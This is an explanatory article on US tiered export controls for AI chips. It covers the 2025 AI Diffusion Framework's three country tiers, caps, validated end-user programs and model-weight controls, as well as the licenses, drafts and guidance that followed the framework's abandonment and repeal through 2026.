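# US tiered controls on AI chips and their effects on other countries

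## AI chips, computing power and the reach of US export law

Tiered controls on AI chips are export rules under which a country's access to advanced processors depends on the group in which the US government has placed it. The most ambitious set was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which sorted all countries into three tiers. It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls. BIS dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. In November 2026 it formally repealed most of the rule through another, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which again singles out certain countries. The three-tier limits never became binding, so claims about their effects rest on arithmetic, comparable cases and events under the later rules.

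### Training a model and running it

An AI chip is a processor designed to multiply and add large tables of numbers, doing thousands of calculations at once. An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, and it works by combining them with other numbers that represent text, images or sound.

Training sets a model's weights. A developer feeds the model a passage, measures how badly it predicted what came next, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction, and repeats this over trillions of words. Running the model to produce answers, which engineers call inference, doesn't change the weights. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word), and inference takes two. For a model with a trillion weights, all used at every step, an answer of a thousand tokens takes about 2 × 10^15 operations. Training that model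 on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26, as much as 50 billion such answers. Training and inference now overlap somewhat, since developers also train models on their own attempts at problems, and producing those attempts requires inference.

Training an AI model and running it require different arrangements of hardware. The Nvidia H100, the usual yardstick for AI chips, has 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes each, a trillion weights fill 2,000 gigabytes, or the memory of 25 chips, and training needs several times that much memory to hold intermediate results. Finishing within months takes thousands more chips. Each correction to the weights builds on the one before, so all the chips must keep exchanging results over very fast links. Once the model is trained, its operator can run copies in many data centers, each on one to a few dozen chips, and the copies need not communicate. A limit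 on the size of a single cluster therefore mostly affects training, while a limit on the total chips in a country affects both.

### Measuring chips and training runs

BIS rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP: the operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

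989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP.

The H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, at about 1,979 trillion operations per second, but its total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies speed by bit length, stays about the same. Without that multiplication, a chip would look twice as powerful whenever its owner switched to less precise numbers. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high again, which assume that half the numbers are zeros, but these do not count toward TPP. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the most tightly controlled class, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that.

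TPP can be added up across chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security requires license applicants to do so for each item they want to export. A thousand H100s have a total of 15.8 million TPP. Dividing any total by 15,800 converts it to H100 equivalents, the unit used in much of the policy debate. Nvidia's later B200 has about 36,000 TPP, or 2.3 H100 equivalents, so a fixed TPP limit allows fewer chips as chips become more powerful. For example, the November 2026 rule allows a data center to supply Chinese customers with up to 12 million TPP of computing power before its chips need a special license, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s.

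Total processing performance (TPP) is a rough measure because it leaves out memory and the links between chips. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but much faster memory, which makes it considerably better at some tasks, particularly running large models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which eased the treatment of H200 sales to China, set ceilings of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second for memory speed.

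TPP measures a chip's speed, while developers and regulators measure the size of a training run in total operations. The number of chips a run needs therefore depends on how long it can take. At full speed on 16-bit numbers, one H100 would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs are slower because chips lose time to communication and waiting. At 40% of full speed, a reasonable assumption for a large cluster, the same work would take one H100 about 8,000 years. Finishing in three months would require roughly 32,000 H100s, and a cluster of 760 would take more than ten years.

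The example of 10^26 comes from the January 2025 rule, which also covered models. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, explains that BIS used the number of training operations as a proxy for a model's capability and would have required a license to export the weights of a model above that threshold. Models whose developers had published the weights were exempt. Gibson Dunn expected BIS to raise the threshold over time. Instead, the November 2026 rule removed the control on weights, and the remaining controls cover the chips and their use.

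### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

TSMC makes Nvidia's leading chips mainly in Taiwan, and other companies build them into servers. Many of those servers reach buyers without entering the United States. US law still applies to them through the foreign direct product rule, which treats a foreign-made item as subject to US export regulations because US technology was used to produce it.

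The November 2024 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* set two tests for advanced chips. The first, on how the chip was made, is met if the chip is the direct product of certain US-controlled technology or software, or if it comes from a factory where an essential piece of equipment, including testing machines, is itself the product of such technology. This covers almost all leading-edge chips, since most advanced chips still depend on at least some US software, technology or tools, according to Gibson Dunn. The second test, on the chip's destination, required the seller to know that the chip was bound for a country on certain BIS lists, or for a company anywhere in the world headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The January 2025 rule extended this test to every destination, and Morrison Foerster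 counts that extension among the few parts of the rule that BIS kept in November 2026.

Suppose a distributor in Singapore buys H100s from Taiwan and sells them to a data center in Vietnam. The second sale is a "reexport" under US law even though no American company takes part, and the distributor needs permission from the US government. If the Vietnamese buyer later hands the chips to another firm in Hanoi, that is an "in-country transfer", and the same regulations apply. Not every transaction covered by the regulations needs a license, so the seller has to check the type of chip, the destination, the buyer and the intended use.

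It is uncertain how well the US can enforce such rules abroad. In early 2025, Gibson Dunn thought the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was arguably using them far beyond its ability to enforce them overseas. The agency's strongest leverage is its control over future supply. In the November 2026 rule, BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements or less favorable export control status, and that the companies involved could lose access to American goods.

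### Licenses, exceptions and presumptions

A license is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to make a particular export, reexport or transfer. A license exception is a standing permission that lets a seller who meets the published conditions ship without applying. The January 2025 rule's exception for small orders would have let a company in the middle tier receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100 equivalents. BIS would have counted all the eligible chips that one ultimate owner received from all sellers in a calendar year, to keep buyers from splitting a large order among several suppliers.

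Where no exception applies, the outcome of a license application depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the license unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Case-by-case review lies between the two. A presumption of denial is formally weaker than a ban, but it discourages companies from applying. When the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the H200 and similar chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it estimated that it would receive 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply under the milder policy.

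### The country groups

Long before anyone proposed tiers for AI, BIS sorted countries into lettered groups for export control in general. Group D holds the countries that worry it, with a numbered column for each kind of worry. Three of the columns matter for AI chips. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) gives their membership as of January 2024:

| Group | Concern | Members in January 2024 |
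|---|---|---|
| D:1 | National security | Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Georgia, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Libya, Macau, Moldova, Mongolia, North Korea, Russia, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen |
| D:4 | Missile technology | Bahrain, Belarus, China, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Libya, Macau, North Korea, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Syria, United Arab Emirates, Venezuela, Yemen |
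| D:5 | US arms embargo | Afghanistan, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Central African Republic, China, Cuba, Cyprus, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Haiti, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, North Korea, Russia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Zimbabwe |

Macau is not in D:5, so chip rules often refer to "D:5 or Macau". A country in a D group can also belong to a favored group, A:5 or A:6, and for AI chips the favored group takes precedence. That is why the 2023 controls did not cover Israel and Cyprus.

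Membership in the country groups changes with foreign policy. BIS removed Cambodia from D:5 in February 2026, after a White House announcement the previous October, according to Mondaq's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues Final Rule Removing Cambodia*. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates from group D to A:5, among the closest partners. But BIS named the Emirates expressly in the chip regulations and kept the license requirement there except for approved entities, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*.

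### From China to other countries, 2022 to 2024

The US began controlling AI chips as a class on October 7, 2022, targeting China. BIS required licenses for advanced chips, computers that contain them and equipment to manufacture them. It argued that China was using such computing power to modernize its military and expand surveillance. BIS issued the controls as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects comments. US export control law permits this, and BIS argued that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Other governments and companies can therefore first learn of a new control when it is already in force or about to be.

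A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the license requirement from China and Macau to all of country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except countries that also belonged to A:5 or A:6. Based on the January 2024 lists, the requirement covered 45 destinations. For 23 of them, the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, officials were to presume denial. Exports to the other 22, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kazakhstan and Vietnam, now needed licenses too, but officials were to presume approval. For those 22, the rule mainly let Washington see who was buying and attach conditions, rather than block sales.

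Under the same rule, a firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau needed a license wherever it took delivery. The control therefore covered a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia even though it did not cover Malaysia itself. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied after the January 2025 rule was abandoned, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

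In a comment on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress raised an objection that recurs in the later debate. A constituent had told the member that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American suppliers. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared the concern about unilateral US controls and meant to keep them as focused as possible.

Two gaps remained after 2023. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil and India were outside the three country groups, so a buyer there needed no license unless it had a parent company in China or another embargoed country. The controls also applied only to the movement of chips, so Chinese companies could rent computing power in foreign data centers over a network, and Gibson Dunn reported that they were increasingly doing so.

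Where licenses were required, each of a large data center's many chip orders could mean another application. In autumn 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened its validated end user program, an older scheme for approving trusted buyers in advance, to data centers. An operator that passed the review could receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. BIS presented the program as a way to spread the benefits of AI, and later recalled having cited health care, education and food in its favor. Little more than three months after the program opened to data centers, the January 2025 rule split it into one kind of approval for companies based in the United States and its closest partners and a narrower kind for companies from most other countries. Data centers in Macau and the arms-embargoed countries could get neither.

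## How the January 2025 rule sorted countries and limited their chips

Before 2025, a company in Poland, India or Singapore could buy any number of Nvidia's best chips without a US license, unless it had a parent company in China or another embargoed country. The January 2025 rule required a license to export the most tightly controlled chips to any country, then eased that requirement by different amounts for different places and companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that it could check for diversion only if the requirement was worldwide, because press reports had shown Chinese companies buying chips through subsidiaries in countries that the earlier controls did not cover.

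BIS told its enforcement officials in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), so any account of how the system would have worked has to rely on the rule's text.

### Who was in each tier

The rule named the members of the top group and defined the bottom group by reference to an existing list. Everyone else fell in between. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's guide to the rule, sets out the three groups as tiers:

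| Tier | Members | Treatment of large chip orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | North America: the United States, Canada. Asia-Pacific: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand. Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland | No license for companies that also have their headquarters in Tier 1 |
| 2 | All other countries, roughly 150 of them | License presumed approved up to a national cap; more for approved data center operators |
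| 3 | Macau and country group D:5, the arms-embargoed countries | License presumed denied |

The rule changed little for Tier 3 countries, since BIS kept its existing policy for them. It is unclear whether Tier 3 includes Cyprus, a D:5 country that the 2023 controls exempted. The new rule's text has no such exemption for the most powerful chips, but Perkins Coie leaves Cyprus out of its list of Tier 3 countries.

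Tier 2 included some surprising countries. Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Portugal and Greece were in it despite being NATO allies, and so were Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore, which are not NATO members. Tier 1 included 13 of NATO's 32 members and 10 of the European Union's 27.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave two criteria for Tier 1. The government had to have measures to keep advanced technology from being diverted, and the country had to have what BIS called an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in the common interest of the US and its partners. BIS published no scores and did not explain why Spain met both criteria and Portugal did not.

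Tier 1 membership did not simply follow US military alliances, since the list includes neutral Ireland but not Poland, a US ally. BIS also did not reuse group A:5, its existing list of close export control partners, which includes India, Switzerland, Poland and the Baltic states but not Taiwan. Tier 1 does include the whole G7 and all of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It also includes the main places outside the US where companies make leading-edge chips or the machines to manufacture them: Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Selecting countries for their membership in those groups or their role in that supply chain would be consistent with BIS's criteria, but it doesn't explain every choice. BIS may have left out Singapore because it worried that chips would be diverted through the country's trading hub, though that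 is a guess.

### Location and headquarters

A company could buy chips without a license under the Tier 1 exception only if the chips were going to a Tier 1 country and the company, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters in one. Gibson Dunn called the exception "nationality-based" because of the headquarters requirement. A Singaporean company could not use it for a data center in Frankfurt, and a German company could not use it for a data center in Singapore.

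Each qualifying buyer had to give its supplier a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside Tier 1, and not to rent computing power to such companies for training the most powerful closed models. The supplier had to send the certificate to BIS only for buyers receiving a total of 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, and the rule would have had little effect on Tier 1 companies receiving less.

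### Small orders and other exceptions

The simplest route for a Tier 2 buyer was the exception for small orders, which allowed each ultimate owner up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. Chips had to come directly from the exporter, so buyers could not go through a local distributor. The exporter had to notify BIS of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, or about 200 H100s.

These orders fell outside the national cap because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted only licensed chips against it. BIS limited the orders to the equivalent of 1,700 H100s, which it considered well below what the most advanced models require. The calculation supports this judgment, since that many H100s running at 40% of full speed would need nearly five years to perform 10^26 operations.

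But the exception had no limit on the number of buyers. Ten unrelated companies that each used the full allowance in 2025, 2026 and 2027 would together have received 807 million TPP, slightly more than the national cap, spread across ten separate clusters, each too small for frontier training. A country could therefore have gone well past its cap through many small buyers, but not through one large buyer.

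The small-order exception by its own terms covered all of Tier 2, but it was missing from a separate paragraph of the rule that listed the exceptions sellers could use for country groups D:1 and D:4. Read literally, that list would have excluded Vietnam and Saudi Arabia, among others, from the small-order exception. The omission looks like an oversight, since BIS described the exception as open to every destination outside Tier 3.

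Two further exceptions allowed ordinary trade to continue. Chips that were not designed or marketed for data centers, such as powerful graphics cards for gaming, could go to Tier 2 without a license. Private companies in Tier 2 could also receive any number of data center chips to develop, assemble or store, provided they did not train AI models on them and the finished products went to customers outside Tier 3. Without this second exception, a server factory could have used up its country's cap on machines bound for other countries.

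### The country cap

A buyer that wanted more than 1,700 H100s in a year could apply for an ordinary license. BIS would presume approval until the country's licensed total reached 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, and would refuse applications after that.

The cap was a single total for 2025 through 2027. Chips exported before 2025 did not count toward it, and chips that broke, got lost or left the country stopped counting. BIS set the cap in total processing performance (TPP) rather than number of chips, so it would have allowed only about 22,000 of Nvidia's later B200 chips.

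Every Tier 2 country started with the same limit, so Iceland and India could each import 50,000 H100s. A government could get that limit raised to up to twice as much, 1.58 billion TPP or about 100,000 H100s, by assuring the US government that it would protect the chips. No country had the higher limit when the rule came out. A company could also start the process by naming in its license application the officials in its government BIS should talk to.

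The rule had no method for dividing a cap among a country's companies, so in effect the first to apply would have been served first. To prevent hoarding, BIS required each application to include a purchase order for actual chips, and licenses would generally have lasted one year instead of the usual four. BIS also set up a public web page to track how much of each country's allotment remained.

The rule was not entirely clear about which companies the cap applied to. One paragraph gave a presumption of approval to license applications from any company headquartered in Tier 1, apparently even for a data center in Tier 2. The next paragraph applied the cap to any export to a Tier 2 country. An American company applying for an ordinary license to build a data center in Poland fell under both paragraphs. The rule's explanatory introduction describes the cap as applying to buyers headquartered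 outside Tier 1, which suggests that the American company was exempt.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), any computing power licensed to a company without validated status would count against the host country's cap. If both readings are right, an American company without that status could have used up Poland's allotment without being bound by it, leaving less for Polish buyers.

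### National validated end users

Companies could also get chips for large data centers through the validated end user program. Any company from outside Tier 3 could apply to become a national validated end user, which allowed it to receive chips for its data centers in one country. It needed a separate approval for each additional country.

Each approved company had its own limit in each country, and the limit rose every quarter. It started at 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in the first quarter of 2025. It grew by about 20,000 H100s a quarter until early 2026 and by about 50,000 a quarter after that, reaching 5.064 billion TPP (about 320,000 H100s) for 2027. Each figure covered everything the company had installed under the program up to that point.

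The Bureau of Industry and Security set these amounts by estimating how large a cluster the most advanced models would require, then allowing a cluster about 12 months, or one generation, behind that. Chips held by approved companies did not count against the national cap, and the rule did not limit the number of approved companies in a country. Five of them could have held 1.6 million H100s by 2027, or 32 times the 50,000 that the country could import under ordinary licenses. A country with strong data center companies and good relations with Washington could therefore have gone well beyond the cap.

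To get approval, applicants had to accept security conditions for their buildings, networks, staff and suppliers. They also had to give BIS a list of current and potential customers and show that they could prove the chips were still in the approved country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers. BIS could add requirements depending on the location.

The company's approval could also depend on its government. One part of the rule required an arrangement between that government and the United States for the company to be eligible, while another stated only that BIS "may" seek assurances. Either government could later cancel the arrangement, and the company could then lose its approval.

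### Universal validated end users and their ratios

Companies headquartered in Tier 1 could apply to become universal validated end users. A single approval covered data centers everywhere outside Tier 3, with no fixed limit on the number of chips. The limits were on how a company spread its computing power around the world:

- At most 25% of it could be outside Tier 1, so at least 75% had to be inside.
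- At most 7% could be in any one country outside Tier 1.
- A company headquartered in the US could have at most 50% outside the US.

These percentages were shares of all the controlled AI computing power, measured in TPP, that the company and its parents and subsidiaries owned. A company could install at most 7% of that total in Poland, for example, and at most 25% across all Tier 2 countries. Three countries at 7% each make only 21%, so a company had to build in at least four Tier 2 countries to use its full 25%.

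An American company could keep up to 50% of its computing power abroad, including any in Tier 2. If it placed the full 25% allowed in Tier 2, it could place at most another 25% in other Tier 1 countries. A Japanese or French company did not have to keep any share in its home country, and could have kept all or none of its computing power in the United States.

Under the ratios, a company already at the 7% limit in a Tier 2 country would have had to install about 13 chips elsewhere for each one it added there. The ratios favored large companies. Any company with more than about 714,000 H100 equivalents could place over 50,000 in a single Tier 2 country, more than that country's ordinary cap allowed for everyone else combined. A Tier 1 company with 100,000 could place only 7,000 there by this route, although it could also apply for national status.

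For both kinds of validated end user, if one company owned the chips and another operated them, each needed its own approval. That would have complicated partnerships in which a hyperscaler runs equipment owned by a local firm.

### The control on model weights

The rule extended its license requirement to the weights of closed (unpublished) models trained with 10^26 operations or more, because chip limits would achieve little if someone could train a model in Tier 1 and then send its weights anywhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security would presume denial for any company headquartered outside Tier 1. It justified this strictness on the grounds that anyone who obtains a set of weights even once can copy it indefinitely, keep it for good and strip out the developer's safeguards more easily than an ordinary user could.

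Companies headquartered in Tier 1 needed no license to move such weights to secured facilities anywhere outside Tier 3. They could also let permanent employees of any nationality work with the weights. Customers in Tier 2 could keep using the models over the internet, because the rule added no restrictions on access through an app or a programming interface.

The control also covered models trained abroad. BIS wrote a second foreign direct product rule for model weights. Under it, a closed model trained on controlled chips in Paris or Bangalore would be subject to US export law if it crossed the threshold.

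Developers had to count the operations in the initial training and in all later fine-tuning. BIS also anticipated that developers might avoid the threshold by training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If that other model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations spent on training it.

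BIS set the threshold at 10^26 training operations, above the models that existed. It reasoned that models below that level were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would do no good. Perkins Coie estimated that the threshold was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time, and concluded that the rule would not affect any existing model.

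The rule exempted open models partly because US export regulations generally do not cover published information. BIS also defended the exemption on its merits. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. Open weights let small companies build specialized products, such as translation software, and let outside researchers and governments study a model's risks. BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now".

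The exemption also affected closed models. BIS would not control a closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model. Anyone who stole such a model would gain little, since something at least as good was free to download. The effective threshold would have risen whenever someone released a strong enough open model. Even a Chinese laboratory could have freed a range of American closed models from the control by releasing a leading open model.

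Companies could also build on open models to some extent. A closed model derived from an open one stayed exempt unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. (The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the control itself has 2.5.)

### Two companies that want 60,000 chips

Suppose an American hyperscaler owns one million H100 equivalents worldwide and wants to put 60,000 of them in Poland, and a Polish company wants to build a data center of the same size nearby. Each project would total 948 million TPP.

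As a universal validated end user, the hyperscaler could place up to 70,000 H100 equivalents in Poland and up to 250,000 in all of Tier 2, and would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. The Polish project takes 6% of the company's total, which is within these limits. The approval would not require an agreement between Washington and Warsaw, and the project would use none of Poland's cap. BIS aimed to decide on these applications within 30 days of receiving a complete one, and promised not to add requirements beyond those it had published. The same approval would cover the company's next project in India or Brazil, but the company would have to notify BIS 180 days before the first chips arrived at any site opened later.

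The Polish company had more routes on paper, but most of them were too narrow:

| Route | Most H100s the Polish company could get | Enough for 60,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 1,700 a year, or 5,100 by the end of 2027 | No |
| Ordinary licenses | 50,000, if nobody else in Poland applied | No |
| Ordinary licenses with a doubled cap | 100,000, shared with all other applicants | Yes, if Warsaw gave assurances and other buyers left enough room |
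| National validated end user | 60,000 from the second quarter of 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 | Yes, after approval |

Combining the first two routes would not have been enough, since 50,000 and 5,100 total only 55,100. Doubling the cap would have been enough, but the company would then have used 60% of what Poland could license in three years. Realistically, the company needed to become a national validated end user.

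The project would then have fit within the quantity limit, since it required 948 million TPP and the limit for the second quarter of 2025, when companies first had to comply, was 949.5 million. By 2027 the Polish company could have held 320,000 H100s in Poland, while the hyperscaler could not have held more than 70,000 there unless its worldwide total grew.

The hyperscaler's advantage was that it could get permission more easily. Its application had a 30-day target and a fixed list of conditions. The Polish company's application had no deadline and might bring extra conditions. The company would also have to show its customer list to a foreign government, and its approval depended on relations between Warsaw and Washington. A lender or large customer choosing between the two projects in early 2025 would have had good reason to prefer the American one. A German company that wanted 60,000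 chips for a site in Germany would have needed only to sign a certificate.

Neither company could train a closed model above the 10^26 threshold in Poland without special permission, because both kinds of validated status barred such training outside Tier 1. But the hyperscaler could train such a model in Virginia or Frankfurt and run it in Warsaw. The Polish company could not rent the hyperscaler's chips in any country to train one, though it could rent them to train smaller models or run existing ones.

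## The licenses, deals and rules that replaced it

No company ever had to go through these procedures. On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the January 2025 rule, would formally repeal it, and would issue a replacement "in the future", according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The repeal took another 18 months. Until then, chip exports were subject to the 2023 license requirements, agreements with particular governments, and a good deal of BIS guidance on what its regulations meant.

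### A rule that stayed on the books

The January 2025 rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations after the announcement. Companies could disregard its caps and certificates only because BIS had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. In *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis warned that the same administration or a later one could start enforcing it again, and advised companies not to rely on non-enforcement in their long-term plans. The warning mattered to anyone financing a data center, because data centers take years to build and pay off.

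In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, considered whether BIS could make such a change by press release. Its decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), applied the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. Commerce argued that it had only told the public how it meant to use its discretion. GAO disagreed, because the policy covered every company subject to the rule and BIS was acting as if it had already repealed the rule. GAO concluded that the press release was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress, but the decision did not restore enforcement.

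### What still needed a license

In practice the 2023 system was back, which gave Washington leverage over some countries but not others. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could not buy large numbers of chips without licenses, so the Trump administration could negotiate terms with their governments and write them into the licenses. It announced that the Gulf licenses would carry "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that the Emirates also had to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent on their own. Ordinary buyers in Malaysia and India did not need licenses, so BIS had no such leverage over them.

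Morgan Lewis found that many of the January 2025 rule's conditions had survived but were applied to one country or one case at a time. BIS took the same approach to sales to China. When it eased its restrictions on the H200 and similar chips in January 2026, it required exporters to ensure that Chinese recipients screened their own customers, to keep prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely.

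BIS also tightened the older controls through three guidance documents published with the May 2025 announcement. In the first, it warned that using certain Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, could violate US law because their makers had probably needed an American license to design or produce them. In the second, it warned foreign data centers with Chinese customers that supplying chips to train AI models could require a license if the models might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The third listed eleven new warning signs and seven checks for sellers. One warning sign was a cloud provider that could not confirm that its users were not Chinese companies, and any data center above 10 megawatts deserved extra scrutiny. Ten megawatts supports about 7,000 H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip including its share of the server and cooling.

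Such warnings have legal force because US export law defines knowledge broadly. A seller "knows" something if it has reason to know it or is aware of a high probability that it is true, so ignoring a warning sign is no defense. According to Morgan Lewis, BIS and the Justice Department settled with an exporter in July 2025 for $140 million, the first settlement of its kind to rest on that broader definition.

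### The global licensing plan of March 2026

BIS nearly issued the promised replacement in early 2026. Its official agenda entry described "a more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI technology securely abroad. BIS sent a draft to the White House office that reviews regulations on February 26, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News.

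The draft turned out to be broader than that description suggested. It would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips to any country, as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Tom's Hardware described three sizes of purchase, measured in Nvidia's GB300 chips:

- Orders of up to 1,000 chips would get a faster review.
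- Larger orders would need Commerce's authorization before the buyer could even apply for a license. The buyer would have to disclose its business activities and might have to accept inspections by US officials.
- A company that wanted 200,000 or more in one country would have to commit to investing in AI infrastructure in the United States, and its government would have to give security assurances.

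Karen Freifeld of Reuters, citing a document the agency had seen, reported slightly different terms. Purchases of 200,000 chips or more could depend on investment in American data centers or on security guarantees, and foreign firms buying up to 100,000 would need assurances from their governments.

These sizes were larger than the limits in the January 2025 rule. If each GB300 counts as at least 2.3 H100s, the figure for the older B200, then 1,000 chips would equal at least 2,300 H100s, compared with the 1,700 a year that a Tier 2 company could have bought without a license. The threshold of 200,000 would equal at least 460,000 H100s, more than the 320,000 that a national validated end user could have held in one country in 2027.

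For the closest allies, however, the draft was stricter than the January 2025 rule, because it sorted purchases mainly by size and exempted no group of trusted countries. A German company building in Germany would have needed only a certificate under the January rule, but prior authorization for anything above 1,000 chips under the draft, just like a company in Brazil.

A one-for-one investment requirement like the Emirates' would force the buyer to raise far more capital, which few companies outside the Gulf could do easily. Tom's Hardware calculated that such a requirement would double the price of the hardware, but that overstates the cost, since the buyer would own what it built in the United States and could earn money from it.

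Commerce confirmed much less than the press reported. In a statement on March 5, it mentioned internal discussions about "formalizing" the approach it had used in the Middle East. It gave no thresholds and denied that it was returning to the January 2025 rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous".

BIS withdrew the draft on March 13, eight days later. The government's website gave no reason, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official told Reuters that the plan "was always a draft and remains a draft". No company applied for anything under it, so it shows only what officials were considering.

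### The American AI Exports Program

Three days after the withdrawal, another Commerce Department agency, the International Trade Administration, opened a program to promote American AI exports. It invited groups of companies to propose packages of technology for foreign buyers. Analysts at Fudan University stress that this program and the BIS draft were separate, and that neither was a step toward the other.

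The program began with a July 2025 executive order that directed Commerce to seek proposals from industry consortia. Each proposal must cover the full AI "stack": chips and data centers, data systems, models, security measures, and applications in fields such as health care and farming. The consortium also names the countries it wants to sell to and the federal help it requests. If Commerce selects the proposal as a priority, the consortium can seek support such as government loans, loan guarantees and political risk insurance.

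Being selected does not replace an export license, so a package for a Saudi buyer still depends on BIS. Morgan Lewis notes that each consortium must explain how its proposal would comply with US export controls, outbound investment rules and end-user policies. The program can make a sale cheaper or less risky, but it doesn't entitle any country to a supply of chips.

### Chinese subsidiaries and the guidance of May 31, 2026

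When BIS announced that it would not enforce the worldwide license requirement in the January 2025 rule, some sellers asked whether an older requirement still applied. That requirement, dating from 2023, covered foreign subsidiaries of companies based in embargoed countries or Macau. For the most powerful class of chips, the January 2025 rule had moved it from a section on particular buyers into the worldwide requirement.

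BIS had not moved the matching requirement for a less powerful class of chips. On the reading most favorable to sellers, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a license to buy these less powerful chips but could buy the most powerful ones without one. Quartz (2026) reported that the question was whether Chinese AI companies had used this gap in the rules to acquire Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

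The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejected that reading in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 31, 2026). It said the requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States because it predated the January 2025 rule. BIS would continue to overlook missing licenses only where the buyer had neither its headquarters nor its ultimate parent in an embargoed country or Macau.

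The move also made the requirement stricter, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026). The requirement used to apply only to sellers who knew that the buyer was a covered company, but now a seller can be liable without knowing. A distributor that ships H100s to a firm in Kuala Lumpur and later discovers that the firm has a parent company in Shenzhen may have broken the law, even if it had no reason to suspect this.

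BIS was more lenient toward chips already delivered. It let genuine data center operators who were otherwise following the regulations keep using and servicing their equipment "until further notice". BIS said unlicensed sales to these subsidiaries had been illegal all along, so the concession suggests it thought some had happened and did not want to shut down working data centers over them.
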